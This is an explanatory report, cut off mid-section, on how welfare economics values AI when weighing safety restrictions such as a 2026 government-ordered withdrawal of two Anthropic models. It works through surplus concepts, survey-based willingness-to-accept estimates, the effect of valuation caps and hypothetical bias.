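# Measuring the welfare value of AI for cost-benefit decisions about safety

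## What a safety restriction gives up, and how economists define its value

When a government or a company restricts an AI system for safety, people lose the benefits it would have given them. Welfare economics, which measures how much better or worse off people are, has several ways to express this loss in money, and economists have applied them to AI since 2025. A US government decision in June 2026 is a concrete example of such a loss.

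On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic had no way to check nationality on short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) describes the order as the most significant step the US had taken to restrict access to advanced AI.

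The two models were three days old. They share one underlying model. Anthropic sold it to the general public as Fable 5, with strong safeguards, and gave it to a small group of cybersecurity defenders as Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards. The government acted after researchers at Amazon got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code exploiting one. On June 26 the department let some trusted US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new filter against the Amazon technique, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

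Users went without for about nineteen days, but they still had AI, including Claude, because the order didn't affect Anthropic's other models. 9to5Mac's *Anthropic pulls Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* relays the company's notice that new sessions would open on the user's default model or on Opus 4.8, the next most capable one, while sessions already running on Fable would end with an error. Software that called Fable would also get errors until its owners switched it to another model. ServeTheHome's *Anthropic halts access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that its writer's development project stopped because the Opus models were much less accurate at it. Other users may hardly have noticed. To add up such different losses, economists need a common unit.

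### Surplus, and why GDP misses most of it

Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month for an AI service and would pay up to $50 before dropping it. The $50 is her willingness to pay (WTP), the most a person would pay to get or keep a good. Her consumer surplus is $30, her WTP minus the price, and the service's total consumer surplus is the sum of this difference over all its users. If the company spends $12 a month on computing to serve her, it earns a producer surplus of $8, its revenue minus the cost of supply. If the service disappeared and nothing replaced it, she and the company would together lose $38 a month. The $20 price doesn't affect that total because she would keep the money the company no longer received.

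Willingness to accept (WTA) is the smallest payment for which a person would give up a good they have. For this subscriber it should be near $30 rather than $50, because she also stops paying for the service when she gives it up. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* relies on this when it treats the WTA for a good as the consumer surplus at its market price, without subtracting that price.

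People usually ask more to give something up (WTA) than they would pay to get it (WTP), and our subscriber might ask for $45. Which number is right depends on whether the restriction takes away something people already have. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) used WTA in its surveys of American users because they already had the tools. That reasoning fits the June order, which also took something away. It fits a halt to future models less well, because nobody yet has what the halt would withhold, and WTP, usually the lower figure, is at least as appropriate there.

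Gross domestic product (GDP) records very little of this surplus. It adds up what a country produces at market prices, so the subscriber's use counts as $20. A second person's use of the free version counts as zero, even though that person would pay $10 a month to keep it. *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023) proposes a measure that adds the benefits of free goods to the national accounts. It points out that GDP can even fall when people become better off, because recorded consumption drops if they replace a paid product with a free one they like better.

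GDP includes the advertising that funds many free goods, but advertising revenue doesn't measure what those goods are worth to users. Advertisers pay by the number of viewers, regardless of how much each viewer values the content, and much of what people use for free, such as Wikipedia, carries no advertising. Users may also give up data and attention in exchange for a free service. Willingness to accept (WTA) is already net of these losses, because people take them into account when deciding how much money they would accept to give up the service.

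The consumer surplus from AI appears to be much larger than the revenue. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), estimate that generative AI produced $97 billion of consumer surplus in the US in 2024, while its main suppliers earned about $7 billion in US revenue. The surplus estimate depends on survey answers and could be far off. Even if it were several times too high, lost sales would still be a poor measure of what users lose.

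Sales do matter for the producer's side, where the June order seems to have done little lasting damage. A forecaster at the research firm FutureSearch re-ran a financial model of Anthropic after the order. *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) reports that the median forecast for annualized revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion, mainly because the company's fastest-growing product ran on models that the order did not affect. This is one forecaster's judgment about a date eleven months away, and its range of $58 billion to $149 billion is wide enough that it could hide the effect of a few bad weeks in June. Still, Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus listed the episode among the risks to its business and warned that similar actions could recur.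 The article gives no figure for the loss.

Business customers do not fit neatly into either of the two kinds of surplus. A software firm buys a model to make something else. If it loses access to the model, its costs rise or its earnings fall, and it passes part of the loss on to its own customers. Household surveys will miss much of this business loss, which may have been the larger part of the total loss for Fable 5, since Anthropic promoted that model largely for long engineering and analytical tasks.

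### Four kinds of restriction

The loss depends at least as much on what people keep as on what the restriction removes.

If a government removed all access to AI tools, people would lose the total value of AI and have to rely on search engines, colleagues and their own effort. Brynjolfsson and Collis's survey covers this case by offering respondents money to give up every AI tool, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, for a month. The answers imply a total value of about $172 billion a year for US users in early 2026.

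The June order withdrew particular models, so people lost the incremental value of those models. This is the surplus they got from the withdrawn model, meaning its value to them minus its price, less the surplus they could get from the best remaining alternative. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter report on the launch, notes that Fable 5 cost twice as much to use as Opus 4.8. Suppose a developer gets work worth $60 a month from Fable for $40 of usage, and could get work worth $35 from Opus for $20. Her surplus is $20 with Fable and $15 with Opus, so the withdrawal costs her $5 a month. Someone whose project fails on Opus loses the full $20, and someone who was already content with Opus loses nothing.

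At $172 billion a year, switching off every chatbot in the country for nineteen days would cost American consumers about $9 billion. A critic could quote that figure as the cost of the June order, but the order did not switch off every chatbot. Companies' own claims need the same care. Anthropic reported at the launch that Fable had changed a 50-million-line codebase at the payments firm Stripe in one day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Judging what the June order gave up requires knowing how Opus 4.8 would have done on the same job, which the Stripe example does not include.

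The risk that a restriction removes, like the benefit it gives up, should be measured against what stays available. Anthropic tested older and weaker models on the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report and found that several could also identify them, and that all could reproduce the one exploit. If that is right, withdrawing Fable removed little of that particular risk. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in the finding, which concerns one reported technique, not everything someone might do with Fable after getting past its safeguards.

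A frontier freeze halts the development or release of more capable models while existing models stay available. The loss is the improvement that would otherwise have come, so it starts at zero and grows. It is smaller than all the progress one might have expected, because much can still improve around a fixed model. In the forum post *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Charlie_Guthmann (2026) asks how much benefit a pause would forgo per unit of time. The post gives no estimate, but it lists some improvements that could continue: developers could fine-tune the models and improve the software that connects them to tools, data centers could run them more efficiently, and companies could reorganize their work to make better use of them. The question has mattered in practice since September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made the commitments examined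 in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026).

Delaying a release is a milder restriction than the freeze. In the same month as the Fable order, OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to a small group of vetted partners, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. Development continued, but the public had to wait for a product that already existed.

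The narrowest kind of restriction blocks one use and leaves the model available for everything else. For example, when Fable 5's filters detect a request about cybersecurity, or most requests about biology and chemistry, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic's early data showed this happening in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, but that figure doesn't measure how much value users lose. A biologist who works only on blocked subjects loses nearly all that Fable adds for her. Anthropic also wrote at the launch that the filters would catch some harmless requests. Exempting vetted users, as the company planned to do for some biomedical researchers, recovers part of the loss for those most affected.

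### Foregone benefit over time

All these cases fit one formula. Let N(t) be the surplus per year at time t with no restriction, R(t) the surplus per year with it, and r the discount rate, the yearly rate at which an analyst marks down future benefits. The foregone benefit is

F = ∫₀^∞ [N(t) − R(t)] · e^(−rt) dt

This is the gap between the two paths at each moment, discounted and added up over time. For a full account, N and R should include consumer surplus, producer surplus and effects on third parties, but most published estimates cover only part of this.

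For the June order, the formula is nearly trivial. The gap opened on June 12 and mostly closed on July 1, so each $1 billion a year of incremental value comes to about $52 million. N is the path that would have happened, not the one users might have wanted. Anthropic had planned to include Fable in its subscription plans only until June 22 and charge extra for it after that, so subscribers lost about ten days of included use, and then a period of use they would have had to pay extra for. When the model returned, Anthropic included it again for a week, up to half of each user's weekly limit, which made up for some of the lost use.

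R stayed a little below N after July 1 because the new filter flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. Thomas and colleagues reported that the Commerce Secretary, in the letter lifting the controls, also reserved the right to bring them back. A firm that believes the controls could return may hesitate to build its products on the most capable model, and this loss has no clear end date.

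Valuing a frontier freeze requires more of the formula. Suppose the surplus from AI grows by $60 billion a year and a freeze stops that growth for exactly one year. Sixty billion is close to the rise in the Stanford surveys between July 2025 and July 2026, though part of that rise came from new users, who would presumably keep arriving during a freeze. This example leaves out discounting.

During the frozen year, the gap grows from zero to $60 billion a year. It averages $30 billion a year over that period, so the loss for the year is $30 billion. The total loss depends on whether and how fast developers catch up. If they catch up within the following year, the gap shrinks back to zero and that year costs another $30 billion, for a total of about $60 billion.

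Suppose instead that growth resumes at its old pace and never makes up the lost year. The gap then stays at $60 billion a year for as long as the unrestricted path keeps rising. If that path levels off five years after the freeze began, the frozen year costs $30 billion as before, the next four years cost $240 billion in total, and the sixth year costs another $30 billion as the delayed path climbs to the same plateau. The total loss is $300 billion. Multiplying the one-year delay by the curve's whole rise, here five times $60 billion a year, gives the same figure, because shifting a curve one year to the right opens a gap one year wide at every height.

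| Growth in surplus per year | Loss if the path catches up within a year | Loss if it stays a year behind until benefits level off |
|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $30 billion | $150 billion |
| $60 billion | $60 billion | $300 billion |
| $120 billion | $120 billion | $600 billion |

Doubling the estimate of yearly growth doubles the estimated loss, but changing the assumption about catching up changes it by a factor of five. Two analysts who agree on every survey result can therefore still disagree fivefold about the cost of the same freeze, and careful measurement of what AI is worth today can leave most of the uncertainty in place. The loss also depends on whether benefits eventually level off. If they never do, the gap of $60 billion a year is permanent, and only discounting keeps the total finite. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, the total is about $1.2 trillion.

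Which assumption is more plausible depends on what the restriction stops. If a government withdraws a finished model, the model can return the day the order ends, as Fable did, which immediately puts users close to where they would have been without the order. The extra value of a single model may also be short-lived. Anthropic later released Opus 5, which was cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. After that release, most users would have lost much less from another withdrawal of Fable.

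A halt to training is harder to judge. If chips keep improving and researchers keep having new ideas during the halt, the first model trained afterward could make up most of the lost progress. But if each generation of models depends on building and using the one before, later generations will be delayed too.

Legion, an Anthropic customer that makes software for litigators and has staff in Canada, took the pessimistic view when it sued the US government on June 23 (The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026). Legion argued in its complaint, quoted in TechSpot's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*, that "competitive ground lost during a suspension cannot be regained after the fact." That may well be true of Legion, but other firms largely gain the ground it loses, and a sum over the whole economy has to net those gains against its losses.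 The complaint is therefore little evidence of whether the benefits of AI as a whole would catch up.

### Four tests for an estimate

Economists have valued AI through surveys, paid experiments, market demand, price indices, and time saved. How useful each method is for deciding on a restriction depends partly on whether it measures the right increment of value, rests on real choices, includes effects on other people, and can value products that do not yet exist.

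An estimate should measure the value of what the restriction would remove. Even a sound estimate of the total value of chatbots is the wrong measure if only one model would be withdrawn, and an estimate of how much people prefer Fable to Opus would be the wrong measure for a ban on all chatbots.

Real choices matter because people answer differently when no money will change hands, which economists call hypothetical bias. Someone who says in a survey that she would need $100 to give up chatbots for a month may take $20 when actually offered it. Users also make a real choice when a model disappears. Whether Fable's users moved to Opus, went to a competitor or paused their projects until July would show something about Fable's incremental value that a questionnaire could not.

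Individual valuations leave out spillovers, the effects on other people. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed hundreds of vulnerabilities with the help of Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5. This made everyone who uses Firefox a little safer, but they wouldn't think of it when answering a survey about what AI is worth to them. Some spillovers are harmful, such as the loss of human expertise. The harms that a restriction is meant to prevent are also spillovers, but they belong with the risks, and an analyst who also subtracts them from the benefits counts them twice.

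The last test is hardest for a frontier freeze, because everything at stake is in products that nobody has used. For goods missing from a market, economists estimate the reservation price, the price at which demand falls to zero, and treat the good as if it had that price before it appeared. But they estimate that price from what people do once the good is on sale, and the models that a freeze would hold back have no sales to observe.

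## What people say they would need to be paid to give up AI

The estimate that AI tools are worth $172 billion a year to Americans comes from surveys in which each person made a single choice between keeping AI and taking a sum of money. These surveys are stated-choice experiments, in which researchers randomly vary the prices or features of the options that respondents choose between. Economists had already used this single-choice version to value search engines, email and social media.

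### From a single question to a demand curve

Suppose a researcher wants to know what a month of Facebook is worth to its users. For each user, she draws a sum at random, say $20, and asks whether the user would give up Facebook for a month in exchange for it. If the user says yes, their willingness to accept (WTA) is at most $20, and if they say no, it is higher. She doesn't ask users to name a figure themselves because few people have ever had to price a free service, and many would guess.

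A single answer reveals little about the person who gives it, but the researcher can compare groups. Because the researcher assigns offers at random, the users offered $20 are on average similar to those offered $100, and any systematic difference in acceptance rates comes from the money. If 60 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second keep Facebook, the researcher has two points on a demand curve, which shows the share of users who would turn down each sum.

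She then fits a smooth curve through the points and uses it to calculate the median and mean WTA. The median is the sum at which half of users would keep the service. The mean is the area under the curve. A user whose WTA is $30 keeps Facebook at every offer below $30 and gives it up at every offer above, so that user adds to the curve's height only between $0 and $30. Because the height is the share of users who keep the service, adding up all users in this way gives the average.

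Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, ran this experiment with American Facebook users in 2016 and 2017. They offered users between $1 and $1,000 to give up Facebook. They carried out the choice of one respondent in every 200, and paid only after checking that the person had stayed off Facebook. The median amount users required was $48.49 in the first year and $37.76 in the second, but the margins of error were too wide to show whether the value had fallen.

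For whole categories of service, they used a cheaper version without real payments and asked about giving up the category for a full year. The 2017 medians ranged from $155 a year for instant messaging to $17,530 for search engines, with social media at $322 and email at $8,414. They suggest that search and email were so high partly because many people need them for their jobs. The search figure is also for losing every search engine at once, which is a much bigger loss than losing one.

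These valuations are used in the GDP-B accounts, which define total income as market spending plus an imputed income from free goods. The imputed income is the quantity of each free good times an estimated price. A good that did not exist in the starting year counts as zero in that year, so its arrival shows up as growth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that, by this measure, Facebook alone added about 0.05 percentage points a year to US growth between 2003 and 2017.

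### The AI surveys

Brynjolfsson and colleagues recruited generative AI users for *What is Generative AI Worth?* through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in online studies. After cleaning the data, they had 1,491 people in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026, with quotas to match the US population by age, gender and ethnicity. They excluded anyone who had never used generative AI but kept people who had tried it only once or twice, about 15 percent of the March sample. Another 44 percent were regular users. Roughly half used AI at work, and a quarter had a paid subscription.

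Each person saw one offer, drawn from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500, for going without AI for a month starting the next morning. Nobody had to go through with it, so the answers may have hypothetical bias. The wording may also have confused some people. The question is about "all AI tools" in the paper's main text, but about "any AI tool like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, or Copilot" in the appendix questionnaire. Someone who took the questionnaire's wording to mean one tool of their choice would accept much less.

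The researchers fitted a logit curve, a standard model for yes-or-no choices, to the logarithm of the offer p:

share who accept = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β ln p))

Here α reflects how willing people are to accept in general, and β, the slope, reflects how strongly they respond to more money. Because the offer enters as a logarithm, doubling it has the same effect on the odds of acceptance whether it starts at $10 or at $100. Half of users accept when α + β ln p equals zero, so the median is m = e^(−α/β). Written in terms of the median, the share of users who keep AI at offer p is

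K(p) = 1 / (1 + (p/m)^β)

The mean WTA is the area under K from zero to $500, the highest offer. The researchers multiplied this mean by the number of American users and by twelve months.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean WTA per month | $98.00 | $124.50 | about $119 |
| Median WTA per month | $3.39 | $11.48 | – |
| Users aged 18 to 64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million | about 128 million |
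| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion | $183 billion |

The last column is based on less information. In their July 2026 update, Brynjolfsson and colleagues give the total of $183 billion and report that value per user had fallen slightly since March. The user count and mean in that column assume that the total uses the 62 percent adoption rate for May 2026 in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* All the user counts exclude people over 64, so the totals leave out any value older Americans get from AI.

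The paper's figures are inconsistent in two places. The 2025 median is $3.39 in its table but $2.27 both times it appears in the text. The paper also reports that the number of users grew by 21 percent, but the figures in its table imply 17 percent. The 21 percent figure probably comes from an earlier draft. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field that summarizes the same study, gives 95 million users and a total of $112 billion for 2025, and a rise from 95 million to 115 million users is 21 percent.

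Frequency of use was the strongest predictor of how much people valued AI. With other characteristics held equal, the median WTA was about $37 a month higher for regular users than for infrequent ones. Using AI for work added about $9. A paid subscription added only about $3, but WTA is already net of the fee that subscribers would save by giving up AI.

The same research group has produced very different medians. In a smaller survey of 502 people in December 2024, mentioned in the paper, the median for giving up AI was 52 cents. In a separate study of several hundred goods and services, with data from December 2024 and March 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a median of $25 a month for ChatGPT alone, about the same as for eating bananas. They called this result very preliminary. Giving up ChatGPT can't be a bigger loss to a person than giving up all AI tools, so the gap must come from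 who answered or how the researchers asked the question.

### How the cap determines the total

The paper does not report α and β for the curve behind its headline figure, but its median and mean imply that the slope, β, is about 0.41. The median is $11.48, and the mean, which is the area under the curve up to $500, is $124.50. In a regression in the paper's appendix, a one-unit rise in the log of the offer raises the probability of acceptance by 8.7 percentage points on average, which corresponds to a similar slope of about 0.42.

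This low slope means that people's answers depended only weakly on the amount offered. On the fitted curve, 27 percent of users would give up AI for a month for $1, while 18 percent would refuse $500. Because the curve is so flat, a change of ten percentage points in acceptance multiplies or divides the median by more than two and a half. The tripling of the median between the two surveys therefore reflects a shift of about twelve points in the share of people who would accept a few dollars.

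The slope matters even more for the mean, which is the area under the curve. At high offers, doubling the offer reduces the share of people who refuse it by only about a quarter. The stretch from $1,000 to $2,000 is about three quarters as high as the stretch from $500 to $1,000 but twice as wide, so it adds roughly one and a half times as much area. Each further doubling adds more than the last, so the total grows without limit, as it does whenever the slope is 1 or less. Taken literally, the fitted curve implies that the mean payment users would need to go without AI for a month is infinite.

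The researchers avoid this by using a $500 cap, and the published total depends heavily on that choice. The table below applies other caps to the March 2026 curve, with the same median, slope and number of users.

| Highest valuation counted | Mean WTA per month | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $65 | $89 billion |
| $500 (published) | $125 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | $202 | $280 billion |
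| $10,000 | $920 | $1.3 trillion |

The facts about AI are the same in each of these rows. The researchers chose $500 as the cut-off because it was their highest offer, and they call it conservative, since some people would surely ask for more. A freelance programmer who would lose a month's contracts without AI might reasonably want several thousand dollars.

The fitted curve also seems too high at the top. In the paper, 12 percent of respondents refused $500, compared with 18 percent on the curve. If the true share is 12 percent, raising the cap to $1,000 can add at most 12 percent of $500, or $60 a month, because fewer people would refuse larger sums. That limits the total with a $1,000 cap to about $255 billion. The total would be no higher than the published figure if everyone who refused $500 would have accepted slightly more. The mismatch also suggests that the published mean is several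 dollars too high, unless the curve is too low elsewhere.

The 12 percent is uncertain too. If equal numbers of people saw each offer, about 270 saw the $500 offer and about 33 of them turned it down. Sampling error alone could put the true share anywhere from about 8 to 16 percent. Nearly half of the $124.50 comes from the part of the curve between $200 and $500, and the survey has no answers between those two amounts.

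Careless or stubborn answers distort these estimates the most. Some people refuse any offer in a survey because they dislike the idea of selling access, or because they lose nothing by turning down imaginary money. Each additional percentage point of such people can add as much as $5 a month to the mean, and so as much as $7 billion a year to the national total. Nearly everyone passed the paper's attention checks, but someone can read the question carefully and still refuse on principle. In their 2019 paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues warned that a few extreme valuations can distort everything except the middle of the curve, so they mostly reported medians.

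Multiplying the median by the number of users gives about $16 billion a year, less than a tenth of the published total. Users' total loss is the mean times the number of users, so the figure based on the median is not a cautious estimate of it. Suppose three people would need $1, $11 and $300 to give up AI. Together they would lose $312, but three times the median is only $33, which leaves out nearly all of the third person's loss. If a government switched off AI and paid every user the median of $11.48 a month, it would spend $16 billion a year and leave half of them undercompensated, some by hundreds of dollars a month.

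A national total therefore requires the mean, even though a few high valuations can raise it a lot. For American users in March 2026, the survey supports a total of roughly $100 billion to $250 billion a year, if people meant what they said. The lower end caps each person's valuation at a little over $200 a month.

### Where the growth came from

Between the first and second surveys the total rose by $56 billion. On their tracking page, Brynjolfsson and colleagues split such changes into three parts. Applied to the paper's figures, the method works like this:

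- Value per user rose by $26.50 a month. For the 98.8 million people who already used AI, that is worth about $31 billion a year.
- The number of users rose by 16.5 million. At the old value of $98 a month, they add about $19 billion, or $20 billion with rounder inputs.
- The new users also get the higher value, which adds the remaining $5 billion.

After March the pattern reversed. If the July total uses the 62 percent adoption rate, new users added about $19 billion between March and July, and the lower value per user subtracted about $8 billion. The average may have fallen because people who start late have less use for AI, which would lower it even if every earlier user's valuation stayed the same.

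This split matters for a frontier freeze because today's models would stay on sale. People would keep discovering them, hearing about them from colleagues and finding them in software they already use. US adoption has risen from 45 percent in August 2024 to 56 percent in November 2025 and 62 percent in May 2026. Existing models can do most of what the survey respondents reported using AI for. In March, 83 percent used it to look for information, and just over half used it for practical guidance or for writing.

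In the formula for foregone benefit, people who would start using AI with or without the freeze count on both paths, N and R, so the surplus they get from existing models cancels out. They lose only the extra value that better models would have given them. The freeze would also stop some of the growth in users, because some people who found earlier models useless would have started using a more capable one. But counting all of that growth as a loss would greatly overstate the foregone benefit.

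Some of the $31 billion from higher value per user reflects users learning what to ask and building AI into their work, rather than better models. Repeating a question about giving up AI altogether can't separate these effects. The $31 billion and the $5 billion that goes with it are therefore closer to an upper limit on what newer models added for consumers between the two surveys.

Even this limit may be too high, because the first survey may have had a lower cap. The estimate of $97 billion for 2024, which Marginal Revolution quoted from Collis and Brynjolfsson, also uses a mean of $98 a month, multiplied by a smaller number of users. Collis, in *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, attributes that mean to a survey of 2,000 users at the end of 2024. The offers ranged from $1 to $400, and 12.2 percent of people refused $400. Joining his seven published points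 with straight lines gives an area under the curve of $98, which matches the mean. Joining them with the offers on a logarithmic scale, as in the 2026 paper's model, gives a median of about $3.40. The 2026 paper reports the same mean and median for July 2025.

It seems more likely that both sources describe one survey, and that one of them has the date and the offers wrong, than that two surveys produced the same mean and median. If the first survey's offers did stop at $400, the comparison with March 2026 is uneven, because the later offers went higher. Cutting the later curve at $400 as well lowers its mean from $124.50 to about $106. The estimated rise in value per user between the surveys then falls from 27 percent to about 8 percent, and its contribution to the growth in the total falls from $31 billion to about $10 billion.

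The dates of the adoption figures add to the uncertainty. For 2025 the paper uses the February rate of 48 percent, but by August the rate was 55 percent. Pairing a July survey with the August rate would put the 2025 total at about $133 billion and leave much less growth to explain. The authors acknowledge that the dates don't match exactly.

For these reasons, the yearly rise in the surveys is a poor guide to the yearly cost of a freeze. An analyst who assumes that a freeze would stop the full $67 billion rise between July 2025 and July 2026 is counting about $34 billion that comes from new users alone, calculated at the old value per user. The rest reflects better models, users' experience and possibly a change in the cap.

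### Longer restrictions and single models

Multiplying a monthly figure by twelve assumes that a year without AI is as bad as twelve separate months without it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think that a year might be worse, in which case their totals are too low. It is harder to put off a project for a year than for a month. The 2019 experiments offer some support, since the median payment people required to give up Facebook for two weeks was 2.7 times the median for one week. But the median for a month was 4.5 times the one-week figure, which is close to proportional because a month lasts about 4.3 weeks.

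The loss could also shrink over longer periods, because people who lose a tool for good find other ways to do the work, hire someone, or stop doing the task. A month is too short for much of that. The survey period is reasonably close to the length of a restriction that lasts a few weeks, such as the June order that withdrew Fable 5, but the surveys are much less useful for judging one that lasts for years.

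These estimates offer the least guidance on restrictions that remove a single model. The paper found no statistically significant differences in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. People who used more tools also did not value AI more, once the researchers controlled for how often they used it and for what purposes. The researchers interpret this as a possible sign that the tools are close substitutes for the average user.

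The researchers asked everyone about losing AI as a whole, so a Claude user's answer includes the value of ChatGPT as well. The results therefore don't show that Claude users would lose nothing if only Claude were withdrawn. Two people might each ask for $100, although one depends on Claude in particular and the other would be just as happy with another chatbot. Many people in the Claude group must also be in the ChatGPT group, since the average respondent used 2.6 products and 81 percent used ChatGPT.

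The survey samples also include few people for whom the newest models matter most. Three quarters of the March respondents had no paid subscription, while Anthropic offered Fable 5 to its subscribers. A professional who uses the most capable model all day is one respondent among nearly two thousand, and because of the cap, her recorded value can't exceed $500 a month.

### Valuations for years without a survey

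The AI series begins in December 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared, so it has no data on what ChatGPT was worth to people in 2023. Researchers can't reliably fill this gap by asking people today what payment they would have wanted then, because people's current opinions affect their memory.

Collis, Eggers and Brynjolfsson (2025) tried to get around this in *LLM Time Machines* by using a language model in place of past consumers. They had eight waves of Facebook valuations, each from about 1,500 Americans, collected between 2016 and 2024. For each wave, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo descriptions of people with the same mix of age, gender and other characteristics as the respondents, and had it choose between keeping Facebook and taking money to give it up. They report that the model's median valuations did not differ significantly from the respondents' and followed a similar path over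 the years.

This test is weaker than it looks. The results for 2016 and 2017 were published in 2019, so they may have been in GPT-4 Turbo's training data. People had also written about Facebook for well over a decade, so there was far more text about it to train on than there was about a chatbot in its first months. And because the human medians have wide margins of error, a model's answers could differ from them considerably without the difference being statistically significant.

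The abstract suggests that the method might also extend forward in time. Such forecasts would help in judging a frontier freeze, because they would estimate the value of products that nobody has used. But researchers could not check them against people's actual choices in the same year, as they could with the Facebook valuations, because the freeze would keep the products from being built. The language model would have to guess what a product could do and then how much people would want to be paid to give it up.

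## What happens when people are really paid to give up a service

Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not pay anyone to give up AI, and they leave checking their survey answers against real behavior to future work. Economists have run such checks for many other goods, including Facebook, TikTok and Instagram. Real payments remove some of the exaggeration in survey answers. They have also exposed a different problem: many people who demand money to leave a social media platform would pay to have it switched off for everyone around them.

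### How researchers make the stakes real

The simplest way to make the offers real is to enforce some of the choices. In the 2019 Facebook experiments, the researchers carried out one choice in every 200, which gave respondents a reason to answer honestly, but a weak one. Someone who would leave Facebook for $40 but turns down $50 has a one in 200 chance of losing $10, an average loss of five cents.

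The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak (BDM) mechanism, published in 1964, obtains a person's exact valuation instead of a yes or no to one offer. A participant states the smallest payment she would accept to give up the service, and the researcher then draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as her figure, she gives up the service and receives the full offer. If it is lower, she keeps the service and receives no money.

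Suppose her true minimum is $40 and the offer is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. If she says $60 in the hope of getting more, she still gets only $80 when the offer is $80, and she loses the offers between $40 and $60, which she would have gladly taken. If she says $20 and the offer is $30, she must give up something worth $40 to her for $30. On average, she gains $18 by telling the truth and $16 by giving either false answer.

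So she does best by stating her true valuation, but misstating it by $20, half its value, costs her only $2 on average. The mechanism also works only if participants understand it, so researchers usually test them on the rules first. To measure willingness to pay (WTP), they run it in reverse. The participant states the most she would pay and buys at a randomly drawn price if that price is no higher than her bid.

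### How far survey answers overshoot

Researchers measure hypothetical bias by comparing what people say they would pay for a good with what they pay when the sale is real. *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) covers 28 studies that used the same mechanism for both. The median ratio of hypothetical to real value was 1.35, but a minority of the ratios were far higher. A larger review, *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, covers 462 observations from 87 studies and finds that people overstate values by a factor of two. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2019) finds an average bias of only 21 percent for ordinary consumer goods.

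*Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) reports that surveys can help reduce the bias by warning respondents about it before they answer, asking them afterwards how certain they are, or convincing them that their answers could influence a real decision.

Most of this evidence concerns WTP, while the AI surveys asked about willingness to accept (WTA). Hypothetical questions inflate both measures, because respondents can agree to a price without paying it, or hold out for more without losing a real offer. The experiments that compared the two found more exaggeration in WTA.

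If everyone in the March 2026 survey had overstated their valuation by a factor of two, the corrected total could still be more than half of the original $172 billion, because the survey capped valuations at $500. Someone recorded at $500 may have had $1,000 in mind, and half of that is still $500. Halving the recorded valuations gives a total of $86 billion, while halving every valuation on the fitted curve before applying the cap gives a mean of about $101 a month and a total of about $140 billion. The right answer depends on how many people would really have demanded much more than $500, which the survey can't show.

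Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the bias is probably similar from one survey to the next, so changes over time are more informative than levels. That works for percentage changes, but estimating what a freeze would cost requires dollar amounts, which would still be biased. If both surveys overstated values by a factor of two, the true rise between them was $28 billion, not $56 billion.

Some economists think no correction can make answers of this kind reliable. They mainly criticize contingent valuation, which asks people in a survey what they would pay for something that has no market, such as preventing an oil spill. Jerry Hausman of MIT wrote in 2012 that the method had gone from dubious to hopeless. He objected to hypothetical bias and the gap between WTA and WTP. He also objected that people often give about the same figure for protecting a small area as for a large one, which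 suggests that they are expressing general approval rather than valuing the specific area. He concluded that having no number is better than having one from such a survey. Richard Carson, one of the method's main defenders, replied that these failures come mostly from badly designed surveys, and that a cost-benefit analysis that leaves out a good in effect values it at zero.

Part of Hausman's criticism doesn't apply to the AI surveys, because the respondents use the product they are valuing. Few people have thought about the price of a clean coastline, but a regular ChatGPT user has a fair idea of what a month without it would be like. His point about scope is harder to dismiss, because respondents in one survey put a lower median value on all AI tools than respondents in another put on ChatGPT alone. A better test would be to divide one sample at random and ask some people about all AI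 tools, others about one product and others about its newest version. If the answers were about the same, his point would hold for AI too.

Carson's point about zero matters for safety decisions. A government that ignored every survey would be assuming that users lose nothing when they lose free AI services, which is surely further from the truth than an estimate that is double the real value.

### Why people ask for more than they would pay

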